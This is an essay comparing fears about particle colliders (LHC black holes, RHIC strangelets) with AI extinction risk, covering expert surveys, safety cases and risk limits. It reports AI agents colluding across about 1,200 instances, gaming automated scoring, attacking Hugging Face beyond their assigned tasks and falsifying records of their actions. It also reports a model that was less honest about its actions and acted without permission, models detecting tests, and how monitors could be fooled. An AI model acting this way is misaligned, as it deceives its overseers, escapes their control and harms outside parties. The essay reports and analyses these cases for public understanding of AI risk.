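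The comparison with companies fails because companies consist of people. An employee can refuse an order or leak a document, and no board of directors would survive the extinction of humanity. An organisation of AI agents need not have any such member. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a primitive one that formed in July 2026 among agents that OpenAI was testing. Within a few days, and without anyone at OpenAI asking for it, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, other agents divided the work further, and they developed conventions for claiming a task or vetoing a plan.

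The last possible equivalent is the record of AI systems themselves, which hundreds of millions of people have used without causing human extinction. That record covers only systems too weak to carry out the feared catastrophe. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026, an assessment by an international panel of experts, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, their safe use so far has tested the AI extinction concern about as little as the LHC's first day, when no beams collided, tested the black-hole fear.

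### What AI systems did in 2026

The July incident is the most serious evidence so far that AI systems can act together against their developers' intentions. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had come to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running the agents on hacking exercises, some of which contained mistakes that made them impossible. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. About 700 went on to join the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

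Some agents risked their own scores to get information for the group. Others tried to falsify records of their actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, they had some success, always on a small scale. These are early versions of several abilities on Axios's list: evading oversight, hiding actions and gaining access to real systems.

Wijk and colleagues also found some support for the sceptics. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and even stealing the answers seems to have been secondary. They weren't trying to hurt anyone. They also thought the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

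People disagree about how reassuring this is. The AI extinction concern requires only that systems treat people as obstacles to some other aim, not that they be malicious, and the agents did behave a little like that towards Hugging Face. But breaking into one company is very far from killing everyone, and the agents stopped when OpenAI's test runs ended, with no sign of a plan to outlast them. Both points seem right. The incident makes it harder to claim that AI systems won't act together against their developers' wishes, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could ever defeat humanity.

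The investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Still, their main findings are about what the agents did, and they reflect poorly on OpenAI. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

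It was also not the only case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. Tests before release have found deception too. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's tests therefore catch deception at least some of the time, but nobody can count the deceptions they miss.

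Richards and three colleagues made the sceptical case in 2023, before any of this happened, and much of it still applies. Species have died out because others competed with them for resources, hunted them or changed their environment. The researchers saw no way for AI to do any of these to humans. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and data centres. To manage without them, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step towards these would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. A superintelligence would presumably see that it depended on humans and try to preserve them. The researchers accept that flawed AI could kill millions, for example through automated weapons, and that extinction is possible, but they consider it extremely unlikely.

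The argument about factories is strong, because nobody can build a supply chain in secret. The argument about dependence is weaker. It holds only if a dangerous AI understands its own position, and the agents in July badly misjudged theirs. A dangerous AI could make the same mistake and destroy people it needed. The checkpoints are also useful only if people stop at them. OpenAI stopped several times in 2026, which supports the essay, but each time only after something had gone wrong.

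### Learning from smaller steps

Fears about AI are easier to test than fears about the collider in one respect. Ord and colleagues suggest that when a theory of a great disaster also predicts smaller, more common ones, people can check the theory against those. A black hole that destroys a planet has no harmless small version to study, whereas AI does misbehave on a small scale. Developers also increase AI's abilities in steps, so they can learn from each step before taking the next.

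OpenAI made this case in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes an internal trial of a model built for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the tests before the trial had missed. They suspended access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Plaga had wanted CERN to raise the collider's energy in a similar way.

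But going in steps can mislead people when a danger appears only above a threshold. If black holes could form only above 10 TeV, years of safe collisions at 7 TeV would have given physicists no evidence about them. AI could have a similar threshold, because a system too weak to escape control gives no evidence about what it would do if it could. Each fix also removes the failures that people can see, and may leave those they can't. Commenting on OpenAI's July post, Mowshowitz wrote that developers who patch one problem after another are "sitting on a time bomb".

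AI models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem physicists did not have with black holes. A good result is weaker evidence if the model detected the test. OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models detect tests and set limits at which they stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

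A new step also doesn't always improve on the last. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than the model before it, so a developer can't assume that a problem it has fixed will stay fixed. Small steps work best against failures that grow gradually and visibly. They may give false confidence about the failures that worry people most, which a system would show only once it was strong enough to succeed.

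### System cards, safety cases and the LSAG report

Without a comparison from nature, AI developers have to argue for safety in other ways. When they release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the results. Like the LSAG report, a system card is written mostly by insiders. But the LSAG report made a claim about every collision the LHC could produce, while a system card mostly describes how one model behaved in particular tests.

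Developers also publish frameworks that set out how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) looked mainly at the first version of Anthropic's framework. She found that it did not rigorously justify its numerical thresholds, and that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, could not establish safety by itself. She also warned that several models together might cause a catastrophe. Two years later, a group of agents attacked Hugging Face in a way that none of them could have managed alone.

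A safety case is closer to what the LSAG attempted. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need something similar before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier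 AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, contain it, and monitor it well enough to stop a run when something goes wrong. According to Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training"), a colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the claims. The dissenting report is a small version of the red team that Calogero wanted for colliders, and CERN had nothing like it. But the dissenter, like most members of the LSAG, works for the organisation whose project is under review. Mowshowitz did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of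 current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

The LSAG argued that the collisions could not destroy the Earth however badly CERN ran its machine. In a safety case for AI, the developer argues that its precautions will work. This makes it more like the engineering reviews of the collider's magnets, four of which failed to catch a simple design error. CERN recovered from that mistake because the error showed up in a pressure test and engineers could fix it. If the worst fears about AI are right, a developer might not get the chance to fix a similar mistake.

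OpenAI does use several layers, as Giddings and Mangano did. Its November post describes overlapping protections, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of three layers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, the chance stays near 1 in 100. Physicists could argue that the survival of white dwarfs did not depend on whether Hawking was right about radiation. An AI developer would find it harder to argue that its layers are independent, since a model skilled enough to break out of its test environment may also be skilled enough to alter the records that monitors rely on, and the agents in July tried to do both.

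Ellis called the collider's safety reviews a foregone conclusion, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. This is some evidence that OpenAI's review process is more than a formality, though Mowshowitz notes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as routine, saying the model would not have been good for users.

A safety argument about the LHC stays valid for as long as the machine runs at the same energy, because protons behave the same way every year. A safety case for AI covers a particular model in a particular environment, and developers have to write a new one when either changes. Under OpenAI's guidelines, if someone finds a new security hole that undermines a safety case, the company is supposed to begin pausing every training run that relies on that safety case.

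## How much expert support each fear has had

Nobody can calculate the danger from AI, so people often ask how many experts fear it. Almost nobody who worked on particle physics or gravity feared the collider, whereas about half of the AI researchers who answer surveys put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more. How much weight their fear deserves depends on their reasons and on what they stand to gain.

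### The physicists who endorsed CERN's answer

The president of CERN's governing council asked the Scientific Policy Committee, 20 scientists from outside CERN who advise the council, for an independent opinion on the LSAG's report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano. The committee set up a panel of five, including Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate whom Cowen described in Science News as an expert on black hole theory. According to CERN Courier, all 20 members then approved the panel's conclusion.

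In the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, a panel wrote that most experts considered a stable, neutral black hole at the LHC impossible. It listed three increasingly unlikely conditions that would all have to hold before such a black hole could threaten the Earth. The one weakness the panel found was that the argument from neutron stars relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that were plausible but still needed confirmation. The argument from white dwarfs did not rely on those properties, and the panel thought it was enough for the LHC.

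CERN's public web page *The safety of the LHC* lists further support. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division endorsed the LSAG report, as did KET in Germany. The society also asked Michael Peskin to comment on the Giddings and Mangano paper, and he accepted its conclusions. CERN also lists Britain's Institute of Physics, but the institute's endorsement came in a press release announcing that its own journal had published the report.

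The page also quotes famous physicists. Vitaly Ginzburg, a Russian Nobel laureate, called the black-hole fear "rubbish", and Roger Penrose saw no scientific basis for it. Stephen Hawking said that more energetic collisions happen in the atmosphere millions of times a day. Edward Kolb, a Chicago astrophysicist, said that cosmic rays had hit the Moon without making a black hole that swallowed it. Hawking's and Kolb's remarks are a good answer to vacuum decay, but not to the harder case of a stable, neutral black hole. The quotations show that eminent physicists were confident, but not that each had checked the step where the argument was most likely to fail.

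Physicists who redid the safety analysis provided better support for its conclusion. Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker, in Frankfurt and Darmstadt, examined the ways a black hole made by the LHC could evolve and concluded that "none of the physically sensible paths" led to disaster.

Nobody seems to have surveyed physicists anonymously. CERN collected these endorsements itself, and a physicist with doubts had no reason to submit those doubts for its website. If someone had asked several thousand physicists for the probability of disaster, a few would probably have given a number above zero, but it is very hard to believe that half would have said 10%.

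### The dissenters

Rössler and Plaga were the two scientists whose objections CERN answered by name. Rössler doubted that black holes evaporate, and argued from his own reading of general relativity. Hermann Nicolai, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, and his colleague Domenico Giulini found that he had misunderstood the Schwarzschild metric, the standard description of space and time around a black hole, and had relied on a rival theory of gravity that had failed by 1915. CERN chose which of Rössler's critics to quote, but those critics pointed to specific mistakes that anyone trained in relativity can check.

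Plaga was better qualified and his case was more serious. Giddings and Mangano never fully answered his point about very light black holes. But he asked for precautions rather than cancellation, so he presumably thought a disaster was possible but not likely. A few other physicists had written that microscopic black holes might be stable, which is a much weaker claim than that they would be dangerous.

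Some scientists who seem to be dissenters only wanted more care. Kent criticised how physicists had assessed collider risk and how much risk they seemed willing to accept, but he didn't predict that a collider would destroy anything. Rees thought the question deserved an answer, but he told CERN "There is no risk" and called the LSAG report excellent.

Other critics objected to how the review was done. Oekonews' *Communication on LHC Safety directed to CERN*, written from the opponents' side, cites the Australian risk researcher Mark Leggett, who found that CERN had met less than a fifth of the criteria for a modern risk assessment. It also quotes Roger Malina, who wished that CERN had discussed the risks "in an open societal context". Leggett was criticizing the procedure, and a review can fail most of his criteria and still get the physics right. Nobody has shown that this one got the physics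 wrong.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, got answers in 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean was much higher because some people gave very high estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

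AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. It got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered. Of these, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

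Those researchers disagreed on what to do about it. Asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. While 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when an open question asked for their main concern. Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

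More recent polls are smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports one by the news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The two figures may come from the same poll, since the first counts only people who chose slowing. Both are higher than the 34 per cent of December 2024, but the samples and questions differ too much to show a trend.

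### Why the researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain the spread in estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 replied. Most of the safety researchers among them came through the Cambridge fellowship he belonged to.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users control. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster expected advanced systems to act more like agents and to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Across the whole sample, 51 per cent expected such a drive, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI.

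Field stresses that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Evidently, people can agree that researchers should be concerned without being very concerned about the size of the risk themselves.

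The least concerned people also knew the least about AI safety. Field's example is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in his table 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The 21 per cent seems to be the share who knew it fairly well or better.

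Field concludes that clearer explanations of the basic concepts would help. That could be right, but he surveyed people only once, so his data can't show whether learning about the subject made them worry or they read about it because they were already worried. The safety researchers were also weaker on some parts of ordinary machine learning, so both groups had gaps in their knowledge.

### The best-known estimates

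Prominent researchers have published their own estimates of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists those of Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives Geoffrey Hinton's, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Evan Hubinger's, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* gives Neel Nanda's. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's, and Field includes Yann LeCun's and Roman Yampolskiy's.

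| Who | Chance | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | effectively zero | existential catastrophe | none given |
| Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% | AI killing all humans | potentially within a decade |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | none given |
| Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | extinction | within the next decade |
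| Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | something going very badly wrong for civilisation | none given |
| Bengio, University of Montreal | 20% | a catastrophic outcome | none given |
| Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | none given |
| Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99% | existential catastrophe | none given |

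These numbers do not measure the same thing. Amodei's and Bengio's include disasters that leave people alive, and Williams's assumes that governments and companies do nothing. Details also change when people repeat the numbers. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the newspaper's summary of the story changed this to "this decade", which would end several years sooner.

Hinton has described such figures as guesses. When the BBC asked him about a figure of 10 per cent in September 2026, he said "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me", which sounds as if he was agreeing to a number rather than working one out. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high".

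Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research on neural networks, but they put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and roughly zero respectively. Their disagreement suggests that knowing how the technology works is not enough to settle the question. Rees, Penrose and 't Hooft worked on different parts of physics, yet they agreed that the collider was safe.

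Some people have expressed concern without giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". No group of CERN staff publicly asked for the collider to wait. Still, the AI firms employ many times more people than signed the letter, and signing it doesn't show whether someone fears extinction, a wave of cyberattacks or an employer that cuts corners.

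### What the numbers can and cannot prove

A response rate of about 10 per cent is low, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. To limit this bias, AI Impacts wrote individually to every author it could reach, kept the topic vague in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. The views of those who didn't respond are still unknown.

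About 760 published AI researchers, 51 per cent of the 1,489 who answered, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. That number would be the same even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the danger was zero. Only a handful of scientists are publicly known to have thought the LHC might destroy the Earth.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for this century. People attend such events or work on the problem partly because they are worried. AI Impacts' sample is much broader, but it may be skewed in both directions. Surveys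 may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), while AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

The survey's wording is another problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. A percentage box encourages round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, and few people would enter one in a billion. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers futures in which everyone lives but people no longer control what happens, so the answers overstate the chance that AI kills everybody.

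The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. In 2023, one group answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans losing control of AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. Another group answered a broader question, which included that cause and every other, and gave a median of 5 per cent. The timing estimates are similarly hard to reconcile. In the fourth survey, researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

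*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question, with answers clustering at 10%. This adds no support, because the models learned from text written by people, including articles about these surveys. When several commentators cite 10%, they may also be repeating one another.

Nobody can have a record of predicting extinctions, but forecasters can show how well they predict smaller things. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts surveyed in April and May 2026 forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of the year. They said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy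 in forecasting other events, said 3.5 hours. The experts expected AI to finish eight-hour tasks that reliably in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Later results should show which group was closer, but accuracy about software tasks would not make a forecaster reliable about extinction.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that experts in an earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. The tournament's superforecasters, who had good forecasting records but knew less about the subject, put it well below 1 per cent. The tournament took place in 2022, and events since then have surprised both groups, usually because AI improved faster than they expected.

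It isn't obvious who counts as an expert on AI extinction. At CERN the question was about particles, gravity and stars, and the people who endorsed the answer studied those subjects. AI researchers know how to train models, but extinction also depends on biology, infrastructure, military command and how governments react. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) brought together computer scientists, a philosopher, an economist and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which is closer to the mix of expertise the subject needs.

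Surveys of other specialists usually ask about outcomes less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts from many fields about 24 risks, and the experts gave 18 of those risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe include a loss of more than $100 billion, which a few bad cyberattacks might cause without killing anyone.

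Gizmodo reported that the researchers who ran the 2023 survey said experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". They added that people who know the technology are well placed to make educated guesses, which seems about right. The surveys are good evidence that concern about AI extinction is common among the people who build and study AI, so nobody can fairly dismiss it as the work of cranks, but they are a poor guide to whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20. CERN's endorsers agreed about a published calculation that doubters could check for mistakes, whereas an AI researcher's estimate of 10 per cent usually comes with nothing to check.

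### Who gains from the answer

Almost everyone who vouched for the LHC's safety wanted it to run. CERN described the safety review as work by scientists at CERN, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a Russian institute. Santa Barbara was Giddings's university, so CERN was counting the separate black-hole paper as part of the report. Johnson counted only the LSAG's five members and said all were in CERN's theory division. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a physicist can hold two posts, but CERN's makes the review sound more independent than it was.

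The Scientific Policy Committee was a more independent but imperfect check. CERN did not employ its members, but they advised CERN's council and had spent their careers in a field that had waited years for the collider. Relativists such as Penrose and Nicolai had less to lose if it stayed off. But none of these people had any reason to risk their own lives, so a critic has to suspect them of fooling themselves rather than lying.

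Some of the people warning about AI extinction work for AI companies, which have commercial reasons both to play down the danger and to exaggerate it. Some listeners think these warnings are sincere, because calling a product dangerous invites regulation and frightens customers, so a company would presumably do so only if it meant it. Others see the warnings as marketing, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. Strict rules might also be easier for a large company to bear than for its smaller rivals.

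The marketing explanation fits a chief executive better than an employee who resigns. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the companies were gambling with everyone's lives, and reportedly did so before his equity had vested. Marketing also doesn't explain the warnings from Bengio, who leads a nonprofit, or the high risk estimates that hundreds of university researchers gave AI Impacts. Amodei's case is harder to judge, since he would make the same statement whether he was sincere, promoting his company or both.

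SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, which is a sincere reason to stay but also a convenient one to believe. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that filmed the interviews, admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

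Sceptics and campaigners have interests too. LeCun was a senior figure at Meta for years, and companies that sell AI do better when people think it is harmless. Groups that study catastrophic risk raise money more easily when people are afraid. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security experts, most of whom judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or beyond what they would tolerate. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk. None of these interests shows that anyone is wrong, and discounting everyone who has one would leave very few people to listen to.

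### The promise of outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and for independent third parties to evaluate models, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr. He committed Anthropic to placing evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, stronger internal controls and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

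Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to act together. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that they could stop on their own. Outside evaluation doesn't answer that criticism, but it could address part of the conflict of interest, depending on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, what they may see and whether they can publish bad news. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and that arrangement has sometimes led to audits that missed fraud. The investigators of the July incident took no fee from OpenAI, but the company still set the limits of their work.

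'T Hooft's panel had an easier job than an AI evaluator in one respect, because the LSAG report and the black-hole paper were complete arguments that it could read without CERN's help. An AI evaluator has to ask the company for access to an unreleased model, its training records and its activity logs, and can miss whatever the company doesn't hand over. The panel also reported to a council of governments that could have stopped the collider from running. No such body oversees AI companies, so an evaluator who finds a serious danger has to persuade the company's managers or board, or go to the public.

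## How small a chance of catastrophe is small enough

An evaluator who finds a danger in an AI model must also judge how much danger is too much. Physicists faced this question in 1999, when two groups tried to set an upper limit on the chance that strangelets from RHIC would destroy the Earth. Both groups called their limits reassuring, though nobody had decided beforehand how small a limit had to be to count as safe. Adrian Kent, whose letters had already led Brookhaven's panel to revise its report, argued that most of the limits were far too large.

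### The limits on a strangelet disaster

The panel began by comparing RHIC's collisions with those on the Moon. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. Over five billion years, iron nuclei in cosmic rays had hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, mostly at lower energies than RHIC's, without turning it into strange matter. Any strangelets (small lumps of strange matter) made this way would have been moving fast and might have broken up before they stopped, so the first version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* assumed that only about one in ten million would survive. The panel also considered four ways to decide which collisions on the Moon were similar enough to RHIC's to count.

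| Lunar collisions that count | Limit over ten years, 1999 version | Limit over ten years, 2000 version | Expected deaths at the 2000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Nuclei like gold on iron, below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Nuclei like gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | none | none | no limit |

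The 1999 version gave its results as numbers of strangelets, which Kent converted into the limits in the second column. The 2000 version allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC too, which made the limits ten times tighter. The last column multiplies the limits by six billion, the world's population at the time.

Later accounts disagree about these numbers, partly because some mix up the two versions or confuse a limit per year with a limit for ten years. Kent's published article mistakenly doubled the panel's weakest limit, and he corrected it in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked him about it.

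In 1999 the panel wrote that the second and third cases still left "a comfortable margin of error", although the limit in the second case was a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent later guessed that the four physicists, though good ones, had mistaken overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster for overwhelming evidence of safety. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, the Moon would have collected some 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. If the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the Moon would have collected about one, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence would require limits about three times weaker than those in the table.

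The 2000 version dropped the phrase, and the panel said it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. According to Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC*, the original report dismissed the disasters partly because they were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence", while the revised one relied on "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws". Kent thought the revision was an adequate scientific response. But he understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get them reauthorised. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

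The second group avoided the Moon's main weakness. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked at cosmic rays that hit each other in space. A few of these meet almost head on, as the beams do at RHIC, so any strangelet they made would be slow enough to survive. Let p be the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The calculation then goes like this:

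1. Over ten billion years, such collisions would leave an average of about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets in the gas that forms a star like the Sun.
2. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them each year.
3. A galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again, or 0.0025 a year.
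4. So p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of disaster is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

If strangelets consumed stars slowly, without an explosion, the limit would be a hundred times weaker.

All three physicists were at CERN. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, so they had no obvious institutional reason to declare RHIC safe. But CERN was also planning lead collisions at the LHC. Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin for those collisions was smaller by a factor of about 53,000, which turns one in 50 million into roughly one in a thousand over ten years. They suggested improving the limit before the LHC ran. The limit would be about a hundred billion times tighter if iron nuclei were as good as lead at making strangelets.

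They also concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this does not follow. If the risk were as high as the limit allowed, 500 million years of running would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. The panel's first version had made a similar mistake, describing the same limit as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", which implies that a risk of 20 per cent a year would be safe.

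Even the better limit had gaps, and Kent (2000), playing devil's advocate, listed several in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no limit. The supernova limit fails for strangelets that decay before reaching a star, as the panel had conceded, and Kent put the dangerous lifetimes between a millionth of a second and a million years. A strangelet might also react harmlessly with hydrogen in space but dangerously with heavier nuclei on Earth. Kent also considered a positively charged strangelet, harmless in rock, that reached the Sun on a spacecraft built with reused detector parts.

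None of this makes a disaster likely, as Kent said. He argued that a limit of one in 50 million depends on several assumptions, and that anyone who quotes it must be confident that each assumption has no more than about a one in 50 million chance of being wrong.

### Counting expected deaths

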